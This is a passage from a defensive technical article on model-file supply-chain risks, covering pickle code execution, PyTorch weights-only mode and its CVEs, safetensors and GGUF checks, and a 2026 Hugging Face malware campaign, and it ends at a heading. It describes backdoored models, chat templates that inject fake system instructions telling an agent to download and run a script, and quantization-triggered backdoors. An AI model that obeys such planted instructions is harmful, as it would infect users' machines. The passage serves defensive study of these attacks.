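The developer hashes each training document and combines the hashes in pairs until a single value remains, forming a Merkle tree. The developer can later prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. This doesn't help much with poisoned data, because the user wants to know that harmful documents were absent. The draft's sample record has a field for the number of suspicious documents found in screening, but a signature on that number only proves who reported it.

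The quantization record has a similar weakness. It lists the checksums of both versions of the model and of the conversion program, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer. A verifier could reject a file with unusually large errors. But Liu and Tsai made a small, targeted edit that escaped their own statistical tests, and they expect such an edit could also stay within the draft's error limits. They add that a verifier on another type of computer can't work out how to build an equivalent program from the conversion program's checksum.

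Even an exact reconstruction would miss an attack that uses full-size weights, since an attacker can prepare them to behave normally until someone quantizes them. The resulting model will be malicious even if the converter is honest and the records are accurate.

### When the signer is the attacker

No signature can show that a model is safe, since a publisher can insert a backdoor and then sign the model. NVIDIA, which uses OMS for agent skills (folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents), says that "signing does not prove a skill is safe." It tells publishers to scan and review a skill before signing it.

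Supporters of signing reply that it makes someone accountable. Google cites PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which researchers altered a language model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's. Google argues that with signatures, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to its signer. CoSAI adds that users can stop trusting a signer who has made a false claim.

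How much signing deters attackers depends on how much they value the identity they sign with. IBM would lose a great deal if it signed a malicious model, but a criminal can sign with a new email account and then abandon it. The people behind the fake OpenAI privacy filter could have done that, and only users who knew which identity OpenAI signs with and required it would have spotted the fake from its signature. Accountability therefore works best when an organisation keeps an allowlist of signers it has reason to trust.

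Withdrawing trust in a signer also takes work. A certificate authority can revoke a long-lived certificate, but a Sigstore certificate expires after 10 minutes and the signatures made with it remain valid. Users have to remove the signer from their allowlist, which also blocks its good releases, or put the checksums of the bad release on a denylist. Neither step undoes the damage on a machine that has already loaded the model. If an attacker briefly controlled the signer's login, the public log can help investigators find everything signed during that time.

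## What runs when a pickle checkpoint is loaded

Loading a pickle checkpoint runs the instructions in it. Python's pickle module contains a small interpreter, the pickle machine, that executes them in order and returns the finished object when it reaches the last one.

The machine works on a stack, a pile of values where it adds and removes items at the top. Most instructions only put a number or a piece of text on the stack. Qin and colleagues pick out the instructions that matter for security, which import a function or a class (a template for making objects) by name, call what the file has imported, or change an existing object.

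Ordinary files use all of these. PyTorch, a machine-learning library that saves models with pickle by default, usually stores a model as a dictionary that links the name of each block of weights to its numbers. This code saves a dictionary with a single entry and prints the resulting instructions without running them:

```
import pickle, pickletools
from collections import OrderedDict

saved = pickle.dumps(OrderedDict(layers=2), protocol=2)
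pickletools.dis(saved)
```

Apart from a header and some bookkeeping, the file contains seven instructions:

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL collections OrderedDict | Imports the class OrderedDict from Python's collections module | The class |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty list of arguments | The class, no arguments |
| REDUCE | Removes both, calls the class with those arguments and adds the result | An empty dictionary |
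| BINUNICODE "layers" | Adds a piece of text | The dictionary, "layers" |
| BININT1 2 | Adds a number | The dictionary, "layers", 2 |
| SETITEM | Removes the text and the number and stores them in the dictionary | The dictionary, with layers = 2 |
| STOP | Returns the top item | Empty |

The file contains the name OrderedDict but none of the code behind it. Python finds that code on the user's machine.

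A class can also specify the function that rebuilds its objects. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class for blocks of weights that registers a function for reading weights from a file. Saving such an object writes the function's name and the filename into the pickle, and loading the pickle calls the function.

### How the same instructions start a program

The pickle machine doesn't check whether a name belongs in a model. Python comes with functions that run operating-system commands, and an import instruction can fetch one of them just as it fetches OrderedDict. REDUCE then calls it with whatever text the file supplies. The machine has no loops or conditions, but one call can start another program that has both.

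A load that ends in an error may already have run the attacker's code. Malicious pickles found on Hugging Face have stolen credentials, collected details of the machine and opened reverse shells, which are connections that let an attacker run commands remotely. Kellas and colleagues note that the danger has been publicly known since 2011.

Instructions that change objects are a less obvious risk, because the object doesn't have to be part of the model. A file can import and alter a table that the whole Python process shares. Pickle can also import a function by number, using a registry that links numbers to names. Qin and colleagues found that a file could alter this registry so that a later instruction fetched a different function. Working out what a pickle file does can therefore require following every change in order, as well as reading the names it imports.

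The instructions are usually a tiny part of the checkpoint. By default, PyTorch saves a ZIP archive in which, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the file data.pkl holds the instructions and a folder called data holds the numbers. A reviewer can extract data.pkl from an archive of many gigabytes and list its instructions with pickletools, as above. This works for an ordinary archive from a cooperative publisher, but an attacker may package the file differently.

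### How common pickle still is

Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 recent, popular Hugging Face repositories, which together contained 9,544 pickle-based files, or about ten each. OpenAI published the most popular of these files, with 7.2 million downloads a month, and NVIDIA and IBM published others. A pickle file therefore calls for care, but its presence alone doesn't suggest malice.

A file's extension is only a rough guide to whether it uses pickle. Qin and colleagues started with 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle. Hugging Face had valid scan results for 8,859 of them, which the researchers took as confirmation that those files used pickle. They tested the rest, except for one file they couldn't access, and found that 685 needed pickle and 580 did not.

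Pickle is much more common among older models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, compared with 9.3% in Qin's sample. Kellas's sample included repositories of any age, which probably explains most of the difference. They also identified pickle files by extension alone, so their figure may be somewhat too high.

Repositories with at least one pickle model had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. Of these, 1.7 billion were from repositories that also had a safetensors version, which users can load instead. The other 400 million or so were from repositories with only pickle models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on the hub.

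Pickle files also come with some models that store their weights in another format. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file recording the training settings. Someone who only wants to run the model can usually skip downloading that file.

### PyTorch's weights-only mode

PyTorch's main defence is a restricted loader called weights-only mode. It replaces the ordinary pickle machine with one that can't import anything outside an allowlist while it reads the file. The allowlist covers what a plain dictionary of weights needs. According to PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, the first version permitted basic values such as numbers, text and lists; dictionaries, including OrderedDict; and PyTorch's own types for holding weights. A file that names a function for running commands will therefore fail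 to load, and the function won't run.

The mode first appeared in PyTorch 1.13 but was off by default. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function, torch.load, has used it unless the calling program turns it off or supplies its own pickle module. Loading the same file with the same script can therefore be dangerous on an old installation and safe on a new one. The setting does not protect programs that call Python's pickle module directly.

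How often weights-only mode rejects a harmless model depends on the kind of model. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one file that the mode would reject. Many of the names it didn't permit came from reputable libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. In a later test by other researchers, the mode rejected only 54 of 3,000 popular text-generation models (1.8%).

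When PyTorch rejects a file, the user can still load it by setting weights_only to False, which restores unrestricted unpickling, or by adding the missing names to the allowlist. The error message includes both options, with a warning to use them only if the source is trusted, but an attacker may have taken over a trusted publisher's account. A rejected file is a good reason to look for a safetensors version before trying either option.

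If there isn't one, the user can get a list of the names that PyTorch doesn't permit without loading the checkpoint:

```
import torch

print(torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("model.pt"))
```

The list can be incomplete because some files build types as they load. In that case PyTorch rejects the file again and names what is missing. The user should look up each name and find out why the model needs it. A file can call an allowlisted function with any arguments, so a function that is harmless in one model could be dangerous in another. Adding names with safe_globals, which applies to a single block of code, is safer than using add_safe_globals, which leaves them on the allowlist for later loads.

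PyTorch recommends weights_only=False for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object instead of a dictionary of weights. This setting may be the only practical way to open some of them, but it lets the file run arbitrary code. Such a file is best opened in an isolated environment, where the user can save the weights again in a safer format.

Users may not notice that weights-only mode is off. The text-processing library flair disables it in its loading function because flair models need names outside the allowlist, so someone who loads a model through flair as instructed never sees PyTorch's error message. Kellas and colleagues checked one popular flair model by reading the model's instructions and comparing them with the library's source code, and concluded that it was harmless. Few users would do this for every download.

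If the user sets the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1 before starting Python, every call to torch.load uses weights-only mode, even when a library requests otherwise. Some models will then fail to load, which shows the user which ones depend on unrestricted pickle. Another variable, TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD, turns the mode off wherever the program hasn't specified a setting. There is no good reason for a model repository's setup scripts to set this second variable without an explanation.

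### Security flaws in weights-only mode

The mode protects users only if PyTorch enforces it correctly, and it has had at least two serious flaws:

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity out of 10 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 | 9.3 | 18 April 2025 |
| CVE-2026-24747 | All before 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 | 8.8 | 27 January 2026 |

The scores use different versions of the rating system, so the gap between them means little. The first flaw, listed in the OSV vulnerability database as *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), let a checkpoint run commands on the user's machine even with weights-only mode on. PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier left this mode off by default, so the flaw affected people who had deliberately turned it on. In those versions, neither setting is safe for an untrusted file.

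The second flaw involved memory corruption, in which a program writes data where it shouldn't. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), PyTorch didn't properly validate some pickle instructions or check that the declared size of a block of weights matched the data in the archive. A malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and potentially run code. It could do so without importing a forbidden function, which is a limit of the allowlist. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recorded by GCVE (2026), listed no known exploitation as of 30 January 2026.

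Automated checks can miss the second flaw because its GitHub record in OSV lists the affected package as "pytorch", but the package users install with Python's installer is called "torch". OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) lists the same flaw under the correct name. A tool that uses only the GitHub record and matches packages by name could report a vulnerable installation as unaffected. Printing torch.\_\_version\_\_ in Python shows the installed version.

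Operating-system packages can also lag behind PyTorch's security fixes. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page still listed PyTorch 1.13.1 in one Debian release and 2.6.0 in another as vulnerable to the second flaw. Users should install version 2.10.0 or later and check for newer advisories.

PyTorch doesn't promise that weights-only mode gives complete protection, even when the mode has no known flaw. Its documentation warns that the mode doesn't prevent denial of service, such as by a file that uses up the machine's memory. It also says memory corruption may still be possible, and that a file can load normally but produce an object that causes a fault when other code uses it. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* advises running untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

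### PickleBall's policies for individual libraries

PyTorch's allowlist is the same for every model, so it rejects harmless models from libraries with their own classes. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which creates a separate allowlist for each library. The idea is that the library's source code shows what its models should contain, so anything else in a pickle file is suspect.

PickleBall starts from the class of model that the library is supposed to load. It finds the types of data that objects of this class can hold, then the types that those can hold, and so on until it finds no new ones. It adds each class to a list of permitted imports. If a class uses its own function to rebuild its objects, PickleBall also adds that function to a shorter list of permitted calls. The separation matters because loading a model requires importing many classes but calling few functions.

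PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module while the model loads. If the file imports a name outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes a stub, a dummy object that raises an error if anything tries to use it. If nothing uses the stub, loading continues. For example, twelve of the flair models in the tests contained leftover training data but still loaded because flair never used it.

Kellas and colleagues tested the system on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious pickles. PickleBall and weights-only mode both stopped all the malicious ones. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), while weights-only mode loaded 157 (62.3%):

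| Library | Benign models | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries. Users of most other libraries would gain nothing by switching to it. The overall percentages also depend on which libraries the researchers included, and sentence_transformers alone supplied 76 of the 149 models in the last row.

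Of the 51 models that PickleBall failed to load, 44 were YOLO models, which recognise objects in images. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent naming, since the policy may list a class under its full name while the model uses a shorter one. Qin and colleagues point out that these models also use custom or potentially harmful functions to rebuild some of their parts. If so, correcting the names may not be enough, because the policy would also have to allow riskier functions.

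Three PyAnnote models and one flair model failed because they used data added to the model object after its creation, which PickleBall's analysis of the class had missed. Another PyAnnote model needed a class that the library keeps only for compatibility with old files. The two MeloTTS models loaded, but when the researchers ran them, they opened another pickle file, which PickleBall blocked. Weights-only mode may look better on MeloTTS because the researchers only tested whether it could load the models. As with MeloTTS, a program may read more pickle files after the first one has loaded safely.

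The malicious models were a limited test. All of them called functions that no model needs, and 82 of the 84 came from collections that earlier scanners had found. An attacker who knew the policy could try to do harm using only permitted functions, and PickleBall's policies permit much more than the models require. The sentence_transformers models imported 5 different names and called 2 of them, but the policy permitted 1,087 imports and 61 calls. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but left open whether one is possible.

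PickleBall also takes more effort than changing a setting in PyTorch. The user has to know which library and class the model belongs to and trust the library's code. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, but the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand for the analysis to work. PickleBall then delayed loading by a median of only 0.42 milliseconds. It is therefore most useful to an organisation that regularly loads models from the same few libraries, or to the developers of those libraries, who could publish a policy with each release.

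### When the Python installation has been altered

All these allowlists contain only names, and the user's Python installation determines which code each name refers to. In the earlier example, the loader trusted whatever Python supplied as OrderedDict. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this trust, and claims it is the first to get past PyTorch's weights-only mode.

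The attack works only if the victim has already installed a package from the attacker that replaces a standard Python module. The researchers assume the model's page tells the user to install this package, perhaps through requirements.txt, a file that lists the packages a project needs. They found 31 such files among the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face. That is about 1%, but a model card can also include an installation command in its text.

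An attacker who has replaced a standard module can already run code in any Python program that uses it, with or without a checkpoint. The main failure is therefore in the installation, and the result is little evidence of how weights-only mode performs in a clean environment. Pradhan and colleagues also tested 2,000 files from two attacks that relied on modules outside the allowlist, and weights-only mode blocked them all. The altered module could still help an attacker avoid detection, because the attacker can put the harmful commands in the checkpoint, and the package may look fairly harmless without them.

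Pradhan and colleagues propose that the loader check the environment before it reads a file. Python keeps its standard modules in its own installation folder and normally puts packages from other sources in a folder called site-packages. If a permitted standard module turns up in site-packages, something has probably replaced it. With this check added, weights-only mode blocked all 3,000 of their malicious files and rejected 54 of 3,000 harmless models, the same number as without the check.

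The check relies on a module's location, so it could miss a standard file that an attacker has edited in place. It also runs inside the Python installation it checks, which the attacker may already control. A check from outside the installation, such as comparing the installed files with known checksums, would be harder to evade.

The researchers also recommend that hubs scan lists of required packages for known vulnerabilities and search public package indexes for packages that can run commands, so that scanners can flag them. These measures would help with packages that somebody has already examined, but a newly uploaded malicious package might not be in any database yet.

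Users can avoid most of the problem by preparing the environment themselves. They can create a new virtual environment, a separate set of packages for one project, and install PyTorch and the other packages from a list they have reviewed. Python's installer, pip, has a --require-hashes option that rejects any package whose checksum isn't on the list. It is also best to start Python from outside the model's folder, because Python may search the folder it starts in before its own standard library. If a file in the download has the same name as a standard module, Python could then load that file instead, even if the user never installed it.

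## What safetensors and GGUF files rule out and leave open

Safetensors and GGUF files contain no instructions to import or call functions, so loading one can't start a program the way loading a pickle can. Both formats store the weights as plain numbers, with a table that gives the position of each block. A GGUF file also carries a chat template, and it can have extra bytes after the weights that the loader never reads. In November 2026, a researcher found that attackers had used both the template and the extra bytes to distribute a Windows trojan.

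### The safetensors layout

A safetensors file has three parts, according to the format description on docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust libraries. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header. The header comes next, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the weights follow it. For each tensor, or block of weights, the header lists the number type, the shape, and where the data begins and ends, counted from the start of the weights.

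A file with a single 2 by 3 table of 4-byte numbers could have this header:

```
{"table":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

The text has 61 characters. The official library pads it with spaces to 64 bytes, the next multiple of 8. The table needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes, so the whole file must be 8 + 64 + 24 = 96 bytes long.

| Bytes | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 64, the length of the header | 8 |
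| 8 to 71 | The header, with three spaces at the end | 64 |
| 72 to 95 | Six numbers | 24 |

The library does the same arithmetic before it returns any weights. Its source code shows that it goes through the tensors in order of position and requires each one to start where the previous one ended. It calculates each tensor's size from its shape and number type and checks it against the declared positions. It then adds up the three parts and rejects the file unless the total equals the file's length. If someone appended one byte to the example, the file would be 97 bytes long and would not load.

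According to the library's notes on the format, the ban on gaps prevents polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats at once. ZIP programs, for example, look for an archive's index at the end of a file, so they can often open an archive appended to another file. Without the ban, one program could read a file as a harmless checkpoint while another opened it as an archive of pickles.

An attacker can still hide data in a safetensors file by listing it in the header as an extra tensor that the model never uses. The file would pass validation because every byte belongs to a declared tensor. Comparing the tensor names and shapes with those of the original model would expose the extra tensor. Data hidden in the lowest bits of ordinary weights, a method that the research project EvilModel demonstrated in 2021, is much harder to notice. An attacker could also use the header's free-text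 field, although the library limits the whole header to 100 million bytes. Hidden data in any of these places does nothing until another program extracts and runs it.

The safetensors library doesn't check the weights' values. According to its notes, a tensor can contain infinities or NaN ("not a number") values, which could make the model useless. The format also doesn't protect the other files in the repository, which can still include dangerous loader code.

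### Where a GGUF file should end

A GGUF file contains nearly everything a language model needs, whereas a typical safetensors repository includes many separate JSON files (NobodyWho, *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*). According to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a GGUF file starts with a header and a metadata table that includes the chat template, followed by a table of tensors, padding, and the weights.

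GGUF has no equivalent of the safetensors rule about total length. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, a desktop application for running models, read the byte ranges that the tables point to and ignore anything after them. The user therefore has to do the subtraction:

```
expected end = start of the weights + end of the last tensor
extra bytes  = file size - expected end
```

Suppose the header and tables take up the first 1,000 bytes. By default, GGUF starts the weights at a multiple of 32, which here is byte 1,024. If the file's only weights are the 24-byte table from the earlier example, they end at byte 1,048. Conversion tools usually pad the last tensor to a multiple of 32 as well, which brings the file to 1,056 bytes. So up to 31 bytes of padding at the end of a file are normal with the default setting.

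Quantized tensors need one more step because they store weights in groups. GGUF's Q8_0 type uses 34 bytes for every 32 weights, one byte for each weight and two for a scale that they share. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has 16,777,216 weights, or 524,288 groups, and takes up 17,825,792 bytes. The llama.cpp project's Python package, gguf, knows the group sizes and can do the whole calculation:

```
import os
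from gguf import GGUFReader

path = "model.gguf"
reader = GGUFReader(path)
end = max(t.data_offset + t.n_bytes for t in reader.tensors)
print("Extra bytes:", os.path.getsize(path) - int(end))
```

Publishers often split a large model into several GGUF files, and each file needs its own check. A result in the millions means that the file contains something the loader will never use. A result of zero rules out appended data, but data could still be hidden in an unused tensor or in the metadata. Düzgün identified four hiding places in a GGUF file and found real malware in two of them, the end of the file and the chat template.

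### The November 2026 campaign

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious. All five advertised models modified not to refuse requests, which uploaders usually label "uncensored" or "abliterated".

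Mir2k prepared its attack in stages:

| Date in November | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon |
| 22 and 24 | It uploads two models with a hidden program and clean chat templates |
| 26 | It replaces both chat templates, and Düzgün runs the scan |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings, with the five repositories still online |
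| 29 | All five are disabled, but a copy of one file is still on Ollama, another site for sharing models |

The hidden program was about 11.47 MB and was stored after the last tensor. The models worked normally because nothing read past that point. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the program, named ollie, steals browser passwords, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and webcam images, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

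A program inside a model file can't start itself, so Mir2k used the chat template to get the user to start it. The new templates instructed the model to begin every reply with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command shell. Running that line would extract the program from the model file and launch it. Loading the model and chatting with it did not infect the computer (Cornelißen 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*). People who downloaded the files before 26 November have the program on their disks but not the template that adds the command to replies.

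Subtracting the expected end from the file size would have exposed both files on the day Mir2k uploaded them, when their templates were still harmless. Because this check only counts extra bytes, it would also have worked despite the attacker's two disguises. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that identify a Windows executable.

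The account timedided published the same small Qwen3 model three times. The files hid no program, but their template checked the user's latest message for the words "What is". When it found them, it added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent, a program that lets a model use tools such as a command line, to download a script and run it. In an ordinary chat window without tools, the instruction could not affect the computer. With an agent, an innocent question could lead to an infection without the user copying anything, if the model followed the instruction and the agent could run commands without asking. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown.

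The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, 1,946 of them from the two Mir2k models. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, puts the total at 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the repositories. Düzgün calls the downloaders victims in the report's title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody has published a figure for infected computers, and it could be far lower than the number of downloads because most of the harm required a further step.

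Removing a repository does not remove copies of it elsewhere. Cornelißen found the Ollama copy by requesting only its manifest, which listed the same SHA-256 value as the malicious file in Düzgün's report. Organisations can also search their caches and internal model collections for that value.

Düzgün also released gguf-radar, a tool that looks for appended data and suspicious templates and can rebuild a GGUF file without them. Cornelißen had not tested it and recommended reading its code first and running it in isolation, since it was only two days old. Rebuilding is useful for studying a file, but for everyday use it makes more sense to discard the file and get the model from someone else, because the rebuilt version still contains the attacker's weights.

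### Hidden instructions in chat templates

A chat template runs before every reply, and its author can include conditions and extra sentences. The user normally doesn't see the text the template produces. The author can therefore insert instructions that appear to come from whoever runs the system, without changing the model's weights.

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), from the company Pillar Security, demonstrates this with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The altered template had no effect when users asked for jokes or general information, but when they asked for a web page, it made the model add a malicious script to the HTML. Fogel argues that altered templates are easiest to hide in models with special abilities, such as using tools, because those models need unusual templates anyway.

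Fogel also found that a repository's page on Hugging Face displayed the template from only the first GGUF file. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the 4-bit version that most people download. Pillar reported this to Hugging Face in June 2025. The company replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, and that it planned no immediate change. LM Studio, which loads embedded templates automatically, answered that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

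Hugging Face is right that its website doesn't run the template, but the display can mislead the users who try to check. Fogel overstates the attack by claiming that it gets past all existing security controls, since a filter that examines the model's output might still catch a malicious script in the finished web page.

Surveys suggest that such templates are rare. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's survey for the data-analysis company Splunk, covered 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, with about 219,000 files. It fetched only the first 20 MB or so of each file, where the metadata is, because downloading them all in full would have been impractical. Removing duplicates left about 50 templates to inspect, and none was malicious. Embedded templates often differed from those in the repository, but for ordinary reasons, such as a converter adapting the model to different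 software. The survey couldn't have found appended programs, because it never read the ends of the files.

*Canary*, an audit with no named author, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models and no false positives. Its result could differ from Splunk's because the two surveys were done at different times or counted different things as malicious. Without independent confirmation, Canary's figure is weak evidence. Düzgün's scan covered 572,184 templates in several formats, and the five repositories it found show that the attack has been used outside demonstrations.

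Some malicious templates can also run code. In 2024 Patrick Peng discovered that llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, ran templates in an unrestricted version of the Jinja engine, so a template could escape into Python and execute commands as the model loaded. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in version 0.2.72. The security company JFrog recommends extracting a suspicious template and searching it for references to Python's internals or to operating-system commands. llama.cpp's own template engine doesn't use Python, so that attack fails there, but llama.cpp still passes a template's hidden instructions to the model.

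### Comparing a template with the publisher's

The best reference for a converted model is the template in the original publisher's repository, at a pinned commit. It is usually in chat_template.jinja or in tokenizer_config.json. The other half of the comparison has to come from the GGUF file on disk, since the hub's page may show the template from a different file. This code prints the lines that differ:

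```
import difflib
from gguf import GGUFReader

reader = GGUFReader("model.gguf")
embedded = reader.get_field("tokenizer.chat_template").contents()
published = open("chat_template.jinja", encoding="utf-8").read()
print(*difflib.unified_diff(
    published.splitlines(), embedded.splitlines(), lineterm=""), sep="\n")
```

A file can contain more than one template, so a reviewer should read all of them. Hodgkinson found separate templates for tool use under metadata names that begin with `tokenizer.chat_template`.

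If the code prints nothing, the lines of the main template match the publisher's. If it prints differences, the reviewer has to work out what they do. Converters often change spacing, fix mistakes or rearrange tool handling. Sentences addressed to the model, web addresses, commands and long strings of encoded text deserve more attention. In Mir2k's models, the comparison would have shown a new French system message with instructions for how the model should start its answers.

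Conditions also need a careful look. Templates routinely check whether a message came from the user, the model or a tool, but they seldom need to check its text for ordinary words, such as the "What is" that timdedid's template looked for. Some legitimate templates do search the text. Qwen3's looks for the marker that ends the model's reasoning, so that it can leave old reasoning out of the conversation.

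Reading the differences can be slow when a converter has rewritten the whole template. PyPI's *ggufdoctor* describes a tool that runs the embedded template on a fixed set of conversations and reports where the resulting text differs from the source model's. It uses two template engines, which can show whether a model will receive different text in llama.cpp than in Transformers. Identical results suggest that the template is safe in normal use, but the test will miss a trigger phrase that isn't in its conversations. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* points out that templates are deterministic and can be inspected, so a person who reads one can find a condition that testing would miss.

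The user can also avoid the embedded template by using llama.cpp's --chat-template-file option to load a separate file, such as the publisher's own template or a version the user has reviewed. Other programs may need a different approach. Ollama can store templates in another language outside the GGUF file, so the reviewer has to find out which template the program will use.

Safetensors models have chat templates too, so switching to them doesn't remove the problem. The template is normally in a small text file that anyone can open, which makes it easier to compare with the official one. Some models, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, come without an official Jinja template. If a conversion of such a model includes one, the user has nothing official to compare it with and has to read it in full.

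### Flaws in the programs that read the files

A file that contains only data can still cause memory corruption, as with PyTorch's CVE-2026-24747. The program that reads it uses sizes and positions from the file to decide how much memory to reserve and where to put the weights, and an attacker can choose those numbers.

Integer overflow is a common cause. A 64-bit number can't exceed 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, and in many programs a calculation that goes past the limit starts again from zero. A program that rounds up an enormous tensor size could therefore end up with a tiny one and reserve far too little memory. *Security Research*, a report that a user posted on Hugging Face, describes such a flaw in llama.cpp's GGUF reader and another that crashes the program by making it divide by zero. The report is one individual's work and not an official advisory, but the general problem is well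 established. In July 2025, the llama.cpp project fixed an integer overflow in the same reader (CVE-2025-53630) that could make the program read or write outside its reserved memory.

The official safetensors library checks each multiplication when it calculates a tensor's size and rejects the file if the result is too large. The library is also written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors that are possible in C++, the main language of llama.cpp. These protections come from the library, not the format, so other programs that read safetensors files may not have them.

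Users can't realistically find such flaws by examining a model. Updating the loading software fixes the known ones, and isolation limits the damage from the rest. The gguf package reads the same untrusted tables, so the scripts above should also run on a machine without credentials or private data.

### Who converted the pickle

Many older models exist in safetensors or GGUF only because somebody converted a pickle checkpoint. The new file doesn't contain the pickle's instructions, but whoever converted the checkpoint had to load it first. If they used an unrestricted loader, a malicious checkpoint could have run code on their machine and altered the new file, along with anything else they converted there.

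This risk extended to Hugging Face's own conversion service. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reported that a team had found a vulnerability in one of the hub's security features. The team, from HiddenLayer, showed in early 2024 that a malicious pickle could run code in the service that converted models to safetensors and steal the access token of the bot that submitted the converted files. With that token, an attacker could have proposed altered weights to other repositories under the official bot's name, and maintainers might have accepted them without checking them closely.

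When a repository offers both formats, a user can check whether they contain the same weights. The comparison has to read the pickle, so it belongs on an isolated machine with a current version of PyTorch:

```
import torch
from safetensors.torch import load_file

old = torch.load("pytorch_model.bin", weights_only=True, map_location="cpu")
new = load_file("model.safetensors")
print("Only in one file:", old.keys() ^ new.keys())
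print("Different:", [k for k in old.keys() & new.keys()
                     if not torch.equal(old[k], new[k])])
```

If both results are empty, the files have the same tensors with the same values. A name that appears in only one file may be harmless, because some models use the same block of weights in two places and the converter may have saved it only once. Different values are harder to explain unless the converter changed the number format, and the user should ask the publisher about them before loading either file.

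The comparison works only if one of the files comes from a trustworthy source. If an attacker uploaded both, they will match. A faithful conversion also preserves any backdoor in the original weights, and conversion to a quantized GGUF can activate one, as *Mind the Gap* demonstrated on three language models.

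## Reviewing loader code for network and subprocess access

A repository with safetensors weights can still be unsafe to load if it also contains Python. The safetensors library checks the layout of the weight file, but Python runs the loader code like any other program, with no comparable check. Loader code can also extract and run code hidden in the weights.

Publishers ship this code for architectures that no library contains yet, so it is often needed only temporarily. Siddiq and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as their example of a model with custom code, but Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* now lists its architecture as built in.

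### What the two flags permit

The trust_remote_code option lets Transformers download and run a repository's Python files. It is off by default. vLLM has its own version of the option. Hugging Face tells users to turn the option on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. Siddiq and colleagues analysed 612 developer discussions, mostly from GitHub, and found that many users thought the option only let the library load metadata.

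PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub, has an option called trust_repo. The publisher adds a file named hubconf.py, whose functions return models or related tools. PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025) gives three settings:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| True | Runs the code without asking and adds the repository to a trusted list |
| False | Asks the user whether to trust the repository |
| "check" (default) | Asks only if the repository isn't on the trusted list |

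Setting trust_repo to False doesn't block the code. The trusted list records repositories, not versions, so with the default setting PyTorch won't prompt again after the publisher changes the code. That setting also skips the prompt for four accounts listed in PyTorch's source code, including pytorch and facebookresearch, as Debian's *hub.py* shows. The functions torch.hub.list and torch.hub.help also run hubconf.py, so reading the file in a text editor is safer than calling them.

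Neither flag limits what the code can do once it runs, and neither applies to scripts that users start themselves:

| Code | What starts it | Setting that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Files named in auto_map, and files they import | Loading a model in Transformers | trust_remote_code |
| custom_generate/generate.py | Asking Transformers for the repository's own text-generation method | trust_remote_code |
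| hubconf.py, and files it imports | Loading, listing or describing a model in PyTorch Hub | trust_repo |
| Setup, conversion and launch scripts | The user, often following the README | None |

A reviewer who reads only the files in auto_map will miss the last row.

### Versions that ignored the setting

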